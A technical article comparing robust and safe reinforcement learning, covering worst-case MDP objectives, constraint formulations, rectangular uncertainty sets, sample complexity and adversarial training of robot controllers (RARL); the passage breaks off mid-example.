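# Robust reinforcement learning without explicit safety requirements

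## What robustness and safety each require of a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that drives a car, learns from rewards which actions to take. Engineers usually train the agent in a simulator or on recorded data, and the world in which it later acts differs from both. The tyres may have less grip, a camera may misjudge a distance, or other drivers may behave in unfamiliar ways. Robust reinforcement learning (robust RL) studies how to train an agent that keeps earning reward despite such differences. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) addresses a different concern, that an agent may earn plenty of reward and still do something it must not do. The two fields share much of their mathematics and are easy to confuse, but whether training for robustness also makes an agent safe depends on what each field optimises.

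### States, actions and return

Both fields describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard definition of a finite MDP, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P$, the chances of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

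Suppose a self-driving car has to turn across oncoming traffic. The state includes the position and speed of the car and of the nearest oncoming vehicle. The actions are to go or wait. The reward is positive for progress and negative for hard braking or a collision. The transition probabilities reflect both the physics of the road and the other driver's habits.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes; in practice it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over one run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward, and averaging it over the starting states gives the expected return of the policy:

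$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Many writers, including Grand-Clément, call $J$ itself the return. He also points out that the sum inside the brackets is a random variable. The difference between $J$ and this sum matters a good deal for safety, because a car's accidents happen in single runs, not in the average.

### Chance, wrong models and wrong observations

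Suppose the oncoming driver gives way nine times in ten. A designer who knows that figure still cannot predict what the driver will do this time, but the model is correct because its transition probabilities already include this ordinary randomness.

Model uncertainty is doubt about the figure itself. For example, the simulator may use 0.9, based on drivers recorded in one city, when the true figure in the next city is 0.8. Friction, masses and brake delay can be uncertain in the same way. The designer's best guess is the nominal model, written $P_0$ below.

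State uncertainty is error in what the agent observes, while the environment itself behaves as before. For example, a self-driving car's sensor might place an oncoming car three metres further away than it is. The self-driving car then chooses its action based on the false position, but the result depends on the true one. For this reason, the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) treats the two kinds of error as separate problems. It also considers cases where the actuators carry out a different action from the one chosen, and cases where the reward is uncertain.

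Distinguishing these problems is useful in practice because they have different remedies. Recording more traffic reduces uncertainty about how often drivers give way, but one driver in ten will still fail to do so, and a better sensor would not help with either problem.

### From the expected return to the worst-case return

The standard objective in reinforcement learning takes the nominal model as true and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The robust objective replaces the single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of models against which the policy should hold up:

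$$\text{standard:}\quad \max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,P_0)\qquad\qquad \text{robust:}\quad \max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return. One simple uncertainty set, in Grand-Clément's notes, contains every model whose transition probabilities are within some $\epsilon$ of the frequencies in the data, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. Researchers often picture the minimum as the move of an adversary, or "Nature", who picks the worst model for the policy after the designer has committed to it.

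In the turning-car example, the best action can differ between the standard and robust objectives. Suppose waiting is always worth 2, while going is worth 10 if the oncoming driver gives way and −50 if not. At the nominal 0.9 probability that the driver gives way, going has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so going is better under the standard objective. If the uncertainty set contains every probability from 0.8 to 0.95, the worst case for going is 0.8, where its expected return is −2, so waiting is better under the robust objective.

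The robust policy is more cautious here, but its caution comes from the lower end of the range and the −50 penalty, both of which the designer supplied. With a milder penalty, the same calculation would lead the car to cross.

Under state uncertainty, the minimum is over observations instead of models. The policy chooses its action $\pi(\tilde{s}_t)$ from the observed state $\tilde{s}_t$, but the reward and next state depend on the true state $s_t$. A perturbation budget usually limits the error the adversary can introduce at each step. Xu and colleagues write all these cases as $\max_\pi \min_U J(\pi,U)$, where $U$ is the uncertain part of the problem. Some methods also called robust RL replace the minimum with an average over many models, which changes the weighting, but they still maximise an expected return.

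In robust reinforcement learning, "worst case" almost always means the lowest expected return across a set of models or observations, not the worst outcome of a single run. A policy with a good worst-case return therefore does well on average in the worst model of the set, but good runs in that model can still offset bad ones.

### Forms of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a condition on a policy's behaviour that is separate from the reward. Policies that fail the condition are ruled out, and the rest are ranked by reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to write such a condition, though most of what follows needs only a few of them.

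The most popular is a limit on an expected cost. The designer adds a second signal, a cost $c$ for each undesirable step, and a threshold $\xi$. Writing $J_c$ for the expected discounted sum of costs, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,P_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,P_0)\le \xi.$$

An MDP with one or more limits of this kind is called a constrained MDP. Wachi and colleagues explain that constrained MDPs are popular because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so most of the mathematical tools for expected return also apply to expected cost.

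The weakness is again that the constraint limits only an average. Suppose the cost is 1 for every second the car is less than five metres from another vehicle, the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per trip, and there is no discounting. One policy comes too close for one second in every tenth trip. Another does so for ten seconds in every hundredth trip, which might well be much more dangerous. Both policies satisfy the constraint because their expected cost is exactly 0.1 per trip.

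A limit on the probability of failure looks at whether a run goes wrong at all. With a set of unsafe states $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ and a run of $H$ steps, it reads

$$\Pr\big[\,s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some}\ t\le H\,\big]\le \xi.$$

Researchers call this a joint chance constraint. At a limit of 5%, the policy that errs in every tenth trip now fails and the other one passes. Which policy should pass depends on what happens in those ten seconds, so the choice of constraint is a judgement about harm. Wachi and colleagues describe this form as quite hard to solve directly, and most work approximates it. One approximation uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 5%, but it also rules out some acceptable policies.

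The strictest common form is a condition that holds at every step with probability one:

$$\Pr\big[\,c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\,\big]=1\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Neither policy passes if the condition is to keep five metres away at all times. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, regard constraints on every state as essential for tasks such as autonomous driving and robot manipulation, but among the most challenging in the field. One reason is that if there is any chance the oncoming driver will swerve into the car whatever the car does, no policy meets the condition. A designer who wants such a constraint has to assume limits on what the environment can do.

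A requirement that applies at every step is not necessarily strict. One form in the survey limits the expected cost separately at each step, so individual runs can still exceed the limit at any step. A limit on the total cost over a run can be strict if it must hold in every run. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares requiring a limit on long-run average cost to hold with probability one and applying the same limit to the expected average cost. The two are equivalent for certain classes of MDP, but for many nontrivial problems they allow different policies and have different optima.

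Safety requirements also differ in when they apply. Xu and colleagues distinguish safe deployment, where only the finished policy has to comply, from safe exploration, where every intermediate policy during training has to comply as well. Safe deployment is often enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, because a simulated crash harms nobody, but an agent that keeps learning in traffic also needs safe exploration.

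### What the robust objective leaves out

The robust objective contains a policy, an uncertainty set, a reward and a discount factor. It has no cost signal, set of unsafe states or threshold. Every policy is therefore admissible, and the objective ranks policies by their worst-case return.

Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards in an ordinary MDP by a positive number $\alpha$, or adding a constant $\beta$ to them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The same is true of the robust objective, because such a change turns $J$ into $\alpha J+\beta/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy and every model. So no particular level of return separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior. A safety requirement such as "no more than one collision in a million trips" has to come from outside the objective.

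Penalising collisions in the reward is sometimes enough to make a policy safe. Xu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the constraint. If no tempting policy exists, maximising reward alone gives the safe optimum, and the constraint is redundant. Turning across traffic probably doesn't meet this condition, since going early saves time on most trips. More generally, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating safety as one more reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, and may not translate into a smooth numerical penalty.

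Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*, describe the gap in the course of reviewing earlier work on connected and automated vehicles. Robust RL, they observe, trains a policy under state or model uncertainty "without explicitly considering the safety requirements". They say the same of robust multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents act in one environment and affect each other's outcomes. They cite five works:

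- Pinto and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, of 2017, train a policy against an adversary that applies disturbing forces.
- Liang and colleagues, in 2022, train a second network to estimate the worst return that errors in the observed state could cause.
- Han and colleagues, in 2022, and He and colleagues, in 2023, take up state uncertainty among several agents.
- Salvato and colleagues, in 2021, survey how well robot controllers transfer from simulation to reality, so theirs is a review of methods and not a method.

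That single sentence from a literature review wouldn't establish much about a whole field on its own, but others report the same division. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that robust RL typically does not consider constraints, and that constrained RL often assumes a fixed environment. In *RobustRLlib*, a recent software library, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) define robustness by the max-min objective above and add a cost and a budget only for tasks with safety constraints. Of the fifteen entries in their comparison of robust methods, two, RAMU and SPiDR, are in the group that handles both robustness and safety.

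The word "explicitly" matters because Zhang and colleagues do not claim that robust methods ignore accidents. The reward in their own system penalizes collisions, but they also add a separate controller to enforce a minimum distance between vehicles.

The term "safe RL" is also used in different ways. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it broadly enough to cover problems that require "reasonable system performance" as well as those with safety constraints, and they include the worst-case criterion as one of its branches. Under that definition, a robust policy is safe almost by definition. However, robustness only puts a lower bound on the policy's expected return, and a passenger in a car driven by the policy would probably also want to know how the car behaves while earning that return. The narrower definition, in which safety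 means meeting a stated condition, leaves open whether that behavior is safe.

### What safe reinforcement learning leaves out

Zhang and colleagues make the converse criticism of safe RL, writing that most existing methods assume accurate information about the state and generally define safety in expectation over whole trajectories. Defining safety in expectation raises the averaging problem again. If the state information is inaccurate, even a correct safety rule can fail. If the turning car keeps an observed gap of at least five metres and its sensor can err by three, the true gap may be only two. To guarantee a true gap of five metres, the car must keep an observed gap of eight, which requires knowing how large the error can be. Xu and colleagues likewise cite evidence that a policy that is safe without noise may not be safe under adversarial attack.

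A wrong model does similar damage. In a constrained MDP the expected cost is an expectation under $P_0$, and a policy that stays just within its limit there may exceed it on a wetter road. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the worst case to the constraint as well as to the reward. In terms of costs, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_c(\pi,P)\le\xi.$$

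The minimum and the maximum are taken separately over the same set, so they may occur at different members of it. For example, heavy traffic may delay the turning car most, while a single driver who doesn't give way on an otherwise empty road may put it in the most danger.

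## Planning for the worst model in a set

The robust objective is hard to compute because evaluating each policy requires a search over every model in the uncertainty set, and there are infinitely many policies to compare. In ordinary MDPs, dynamic programming avoids this kind of search by working out the values of states one step at a time. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) extended dynamic programming to worst-case models. The method requires an uncertainty set with a particular structure, which makes it fast but also causes its main weakness.

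### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum. Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers plausible after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

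$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Evaluating the right-hand side once is called a "backup". Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. It earns a reward if it arrives and nothing if it fails. The task ends either way, so there is no later value to add.

| Action | Reward on success | Nominal probability | Interval | Nominal value | Robust value |
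|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1 | 7.84 | 7.6 |

The ordinary backup selects Fast and the robust backup selects Slow. If the lower end of the interval for Fast were above 0.76, both would select Fast. If the nominal probabilities are right, the cautious choice, Slow, yields 1.16 less per delivery on average than Fast.

The backup for the previous state then uses the robust value of 7.6. If that state always leads to this choice, with no reward on the way and $\gamma=0.9$, its value is $0.9\times 7.6=6.84$.

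### Why repeated backups converge

In a longer task, the values on the right-hand side are unknown too. Robust value iteration starts from any guess at them, backs up every state, and repeats with the new values. It converges because each round brings any two guesses closer together.

Suppose two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution $p$, the two sums differ by at most $\gamma d$, because $p$ only averages the differences and $\gamma$ shrinks them. The minimum and maximum cannot widen this gap. If every number in a list moves by at most $\gamma d$, then so do the smallest and the largest. Writing $T$ for a backup of all states at once,

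$$\lVert Tv-Tw\rVert_\infty\le\gamma\,\lVert v-w\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference in any state. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. It has exactly one solution $v=Tv$, and value iteration approaches it from any starting guess. At $\gamma=0.9$, 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth; at $\gamma=0.99$ it takes about 230.

Grand-Clément proves the contraction for every closed and bounded uncertainty set, which guarantees that a solution exists. Connecting that solution to the robust objective requires a further condition, rectangularity, without which the solution may not be the worst-case return of any policy.

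### Rectangularity

An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state distribution for each state-action pair independently. It is $s$-rectangular if the choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. The sets are called rectangular because a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed horizontal coordinate with an allowed vertical one.

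Independence makes the problem tractable because it turns the adversary's task into an MDP. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's actions in state $s$ are the distributions allowed there, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary can then find the worst model one state at a time, just as an agent finds its best policy.

When the set links the states, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. The states are like towns joined by one-way roads, and a traveller with no decisions to make earns 1 on each visit home. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities into each town must add up to one, as must those out of it. This limits the average time between visits home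 to at most the number of towns. The return can fall to the lowest value this limit allows exactly when some round trip visits every town once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether such a trip exists.

An $(s,a)$-rectangular problem needs no randomisation, while an $s$-rectangular one may. Suppose exactly one of two roads is open and a driver does not know which. With an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary can choose separately for each action, so it can close both roads, and the worst-case chance of getting through is zero. An $s$-rectangular set can preserve the fact that one road is open, so a driver who tosses a coin gets through half the time.

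Memory can also help. In an example in Grand-Clément's notes, the agent repeatedly faces much the same choice, and the open road never changes. At $\gamma=0.9$, tossing a coin every time earns 2.37 in the worst case, while tossing it once and then using the road found to be open earns 4.29. The advantage disappears if the set also contains every mixture of the two models, because the adversary can then make each road equally likely to be open on every visit, so the agent learns nothing from past trips. Grand-Clément proves that for $s$-rectangular sets containing all such mixtures, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that general sets may require policies with memory.

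### The cost of independence

Rectangularity can be too pessimistic because real sources of error often affect many states together. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green, then its exact colour.

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are blue, and the rest are green. The chance of drawing red is one third however many are blue. But a rectangular set lets the adversary use one urn for the first announcement, whether the ball is green, and a different urn for the second, whether it is red. With 15 blue balls, the chance that the ball is not green is 45/90, or 0.5. With 45 blue balls, the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is 30/75, or 0.4. Multiplying these gives a worst-case chance of red of 0.2, which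 is impossible with any single urn. A car designer faces the same problem when one unknown, such as the grip of the road, determines the risk at every corner.

Rectangularity also lets the adversary change its distribution each time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar proves that this freedom makes no difference to a policy that always treats a state the same way, since the worst response to such a policy is itself fixed. He concludes that the problems with rectangularity disappear for such policies. That seems too strong, because the urn bet involves no decision and still gets a worst-case probability of 0.2. The problem there is that rectangularity removes the link between two different states.

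For agents that learn as they act, it matters whether the model can change, because they could identify a fixed one. Iyengar suggests looking at how quickly conditions change. In a road network, delays may well have shifted by the time a vehicle returns to the same junction, so it is reasonable to treat the delay at each visit as an independent choice. In a fast data network, the same unknown delay may persist over many returns.

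Some less pessimistic sets remain tractable. In an $r$-rectangular set, the transitions from all states are mixtures of the same few uncertain distributions, so one bad distribution can affect many states at once. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines this structure with $s$-rectangularity and generalises both. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang find in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that only $s$-rectangular models are tractable "in all generality", although many others are tractable in a weaker sense.

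### Building the set from data

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, sort uncertainty sets into parametric, moment-based and discrepancy-based ones. A parametric set might allow a range of values for a friction coefficient, and a moment-based set might restrict the mean of a distribution. Discrepancy-based sets contain every distribution within some distance $\delta$ of an estimate $q$, and most of the sample-size theory concerns these. There are several common ways to measure the distance from $q$ to another distribution $p$:

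- **Total variation** is $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-q(s')|$, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary moves it from the best next states to the worst. Lowering Fast's success probability from 0.9 to 0.7 takes a radius of 0.2.
- **Chi-square** distance is $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-q(s'))^2/q(s')$, so a given change counts for more when the outcome was unlikely to begin with. The same reduction takes a radius of 0.44.
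- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/q(s')\big)$, which is closely tied to the statistics of estimated frequencies. Here the radius is 0.15.
- **Wasserstein** distance is the least total cost of moving the probability, where the cost depends on how far apart the states are. Moving a robot's predicted position by a centimetre costs less than moving it by a metre.

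The choice of distance affects which dangers the set can include. KL and chi-square distances are infinite if $p$ gives any probability to an outcome that has probability zero under $q$. If the recorded trips contain no collisions and the designer uses their frequencies as $q$, collisions have probability zero in every model in the set, however large its radius. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can include models with collisions, provided the designer has listed collision as a state.

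For KL sets, statistical theory connects the radius to the amount of data. If the records contain $n$ observations of a state-action pair with $k$ possible next states, Iyengar sets the radius to

$$\delta=\frac{F^{-1}_{k-1}(\omega)}{2n},$$

where $\omega$ is the desired confidence and $F_{k-1}$ is the cumulative distribution of a chi-square variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For two outcomes and 95% confidence, this gives $\delta\approx1.92/n$. The delivery robot's lower limit of 0.7 for Fast corresponds to only about a dozen observations, too few for the approximation to be reliable. With 100 observations of each action and the same nominal probabilities, the lower limits become about 0.84 for Fast and 0.95 for Slow. Fast then has a robust value of about 8.4 against 7.6, so the robot can go fast again.

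Iyengar advises against sets based on two other popular distances, the largest difference in any single probability and the Euclidean distance, because these distances have no basis in statistical theory and the radius of the sets is nearly impossible to choose.

### What the computation costs

Each robust backup contains a minimisation over distributions. For KL sets, a standard result replaces the search over a probability for every next state with a search over one number $\lambda$. If $V(s')$ stands for the reward plus discounted value on reaching $s'$, then

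$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) write that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", based on their method for KL sets. Iyengar's timings, for chi-square sets, are less favourable. On random problems with 500 states, robust and ordinary value iteration both needed about 150 rounds, but the robust version took nearly twice as long. At 2,000 states it took almost five times as long. He warns that his code was not optimised, and both slowdowns are small compared with the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem.

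Iyengar also tested the resulting policies on three simulated stopping problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between collecting a reward and paying to continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. A higher worst-case value was expected, since he measured it over the same set he had used to compute the robust policy. The size of the gain is informative, but he calls the experiments preliminary.

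### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a designer builds the set $\mathcal{P}$ from data, computes an optimal robust policy $\hat\pi$, and finds that its worst-case return is $z$. If the true model $P_{\text{true}}$ is in the set, the policy's expected return under it must be at least $z$, because $z$ is the minimum over the whole set. Grand-Clément states the result as

$$\Pr\big[J(\hat\pi,P_{\text{true}})\ge z\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[P_{\text{true}}\in\mathcal{P}\big],$$

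where the probability is over the data. Wiesemann and colleagues use this logic to give the policy a confidence level. From a record of past observations they construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$, and their policy then achieves at least its computed worst-case return with at least that confidence. If the true model lies outside the region, the policy may still earn $z$, but nothing guarantees it.

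The confidence has to apply to the whole model, but Iyengar's formula sets it for one state-action pair at a time. If 100 pairs each have an independent 95% chance that their set contains the true transition probabilities, the chance that all 100 sets do is about 0.6%. Raising the confidence for each pair to 99.95% raises the overall chance to 95%, but for pairs with two outcomes it roughly triples the set's radius and makes the policy more cautious.

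The bound also applies only to an average, so the robot can meet its guaranteed 7.6 on the slow route even if one delivery in twenty fails.

### How much data a robust policy needs

In distributionally robust RL, even the nominal model is unknown, and the learner has only samples from it. The usual theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner queries. The sample complexity is the number of queries needed to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

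Ordinary RL with rewards between 0 and 1 needs on the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2\big)$ samples, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Whether robust RL needs more depends on the distance. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) collect the best earlier bounds and add new ones for KL in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The table applies these bounds to $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.2$. The KL row also assumes that the smallest nonzero transition probability, $p_\wedge$, is 0.01. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only their rough sizes are meaningful.

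| Uncertainty set | Samples per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary RL) | 1 million |
| Total variation | 50,000 |
| Chi-square | 21 million to 46 million |
| KL | 24 million to about 100 million |

Where there are two figures, the lower is a proven minimum for any algorithm and the higher is enough for a known algorithm. A radius of 0.2 means something different in each row, so the table does not show which distance is best.

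Total variation needs fewer samples because the adversary can send a fifth of the probability to the worst state at every step. Even from the best state, the agent then has a large chance of soon reaching the worst one, so the values of any two states differ by at most about $1/\delta=5$, where in ordinary RL they could differ by 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore matter less. This makes the policy easier to learn, but it is trained to perform against a very strong adversary.

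For KL sets, the best previous upper bound in this example would have been about 10 billion samples, roughly a hundred times the new one. Unlike the old bound, the new one also shrinks to match as the radius goes to zero and the robust problem turns into the ordinary one.

At the other extreme, once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_\wedge)$, the adversary can choose any outcome that is possible under the nominal model and raise its probability to one. For the delivery robot, this happens at a radius of about 3.9, and both routes then have a robust value of zero. At this point only the set of possible outcomes matters, and Wang and colleagues show that about $1/p_\wedge$ samples per pair are both necessary and sufficient.

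A robot on a real road must reach a state before it can observe what happens there. *ORVIT* (2025) gives algorithms for this online setting, with episodes of $H$ steps. For chi-square sets, its upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets, the upper bound has an extra factor of $\exp(2H^2)$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ when $H=5$. The lower bound has no such factor, so it is unclear how hard the KL problem is online.

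*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, both from 2026, study learning guarantees for the long-run average reward per step, a measure that suits machines that run without a natural end.

Most of these bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. That is manageable for an inventory or a small network, but a camera image has far more possible values than any table could list. For tasks with that many states, researchers approximate the minimum, for example by training a second neural network as the adversary.

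## Training against a learned source of disturbances

A neural network can act as the adversary in the robust objective by learning which disturbances most reduce the agent's return. The approach grew out of control engineering, where engineers already routinely treated errors in the model as an outside disturbance.

### Modelling errors as forces

Suppose a simulator gives a cart's mass as 10 kg, but the real cart weighs 12.5 kg. When the controller applies 20 newtons, the simulator predicts an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the real cart accelerates at 1.6 m/s². A 10 kg cart would move the same way if a force of 4 newtons pushed back on it. The designer can therefore keep the wrong simulator and add an opposing force to it. This force is always a fifth of whatever the controller applies, so it is not random noise.

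H-infinity control is a method for designing controllers that withstand such disturbances. Let $w(t)$ be the disturbance at time $t$ and $z(t)$ the error to keep small, such as the angle of a pole from the vertical. The controller has a gain of at most $g$ if, starting from rest,

$$\int_0^\infty \lVert z(t)\rVert^2\,dt\;\le\;g^2\int_0^\infty\lVert w(t)\rVert^2\,dt\qquad\text{for every disturbance } w.$$

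A limit on the gain is useful because a disturbance can lead to further disturbances. When one moves the cart off course, the controller reacts, and the error in the modelled mass turns that reaction into a new disturbance. If the first half of this loop at most doubles a signal and the second half multiplies it by at most 0.4, each trip round the loop multiplies it by at most 0.8, so the signal dies out. The small gain theorem generalises this result, showing that the system is stable for every modelling error whose gain is below $1/g$.

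Moving all terms to one side turns the condition into a game. The controller minimises $\int(\lVert z\rVert^2-g^2\lVert w\rVert^2)\,dt$ and a "disturber" maximises it, with a penalty of $g^2$ for each unit of squared force the disturber uses. If no disturber can make the integral positive, the gain is at most $g$.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2005) brought this game into reinforcement learning. They trained an actor that chooses the control, a disturber that chooses the disturbance, and a critic that estimates the value. On a simplified, linear pendulum, the learned solution matched the one from H-infinity theory. In a harder test from their earlier conference paper, a robust controller and a standard one learned to swing up a 1 kg pendulum, then had to swing up a 3 kg pendulum with thirty times the friction. Only the robust controller succeeded, although the standard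 one needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

The same paper contains two early signs of trouble. The linear experiment started from a controller that was already stable, and the method finds no suitable policy if $g$ is too small, because the penalty on the disturber's force is then too small.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). RARL trains a "protagonist" to do the task and an adversary to disturb it. The adversary now has a maximum force, its perturbation budget, instead of a penalty for using force.

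At each step both networks observe the true state and choose an action, and the next state depends on both actions. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which makes the game zero-sum. Writing $\pi$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the protagonist's action and $w_t$ the adversary's force. Solving this game exactly is impractical for large problems, so RARL alternates between the players:

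1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Simulate runs in which both networks act, and use them to improve the protagonist. Repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Simulate new runs and improve the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The improvements come from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. The adversary must keep learning because otherwise the protagonist could adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes and remain vulnerable to others.

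The designer also decides where the adversary can push. For example, Pinto and colleagues let it apply outside forces to a walking robot's feet, while the robot can only drive its joints. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push an upright pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up to keep the pole from falling, which can carry it out of bounds. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

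### What the experiments measured

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds and compared the results with ordinary TRPO. The table shows the mean reward of the best policy from each method, with no disturbance during the test.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | 1000 | 1000 |
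| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy earned about 7% more reward on HalfCheetah and 8% more on Walker2d, and the two methods' best policies were equal or nearly equal on the other three tasks. Averaged over all seeds, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. The best policies were about equal on Hopper, so RARL's higher average there came mostly from improving the weaker seeds.

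In a second test, a newly trained adversary attacked each finished policy. The RARL policies performed better, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. The tests with changed mass and friction are more informative because both were fixed during training. RARL policies kept more of their reward when either one changed, and did better on most combinations of the two for Hopper and HalfCheetah. This supports the idea that forces can substitute for modelling errors in training, at least for errors in mass and friction on simulated robots.

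All these tests measured only reward. The paper does not define the reward, explain how a fall affects it, or report the number of falls. Suppose one walker earns 4 per step and never falls in 1,000 steps, while another earns 6 per step but in half its runs falls at step 400, which ends the run. The first walker averages 4,000 per run and the second 4,200. A higher reward on Walker2d could therefore come with either more falls or fewer.

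Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task. If every push immediately knocks the walker over, all its actions receive about the same reward, so it cannot learn which are better.

### When alternating training produces an unstable controller

A badly chosen starting policy or update schedule can also make RARL fail. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) shows this for linear quadratic systems, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In these systems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and both actions, and costs are quadratic.

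In their one-dimensional example, the state $x$ is a deviation from a target. Each player's action is proportional to $x$. If $k$ is the strength of the protagonist's correction and $\ell$ the strength of the adversary's push, then, with the paper's signs rearranged,

$$x_{t+1}=f\,x_t,\qquad f=2.7-0.45\,k+0.15\,\ell.$$

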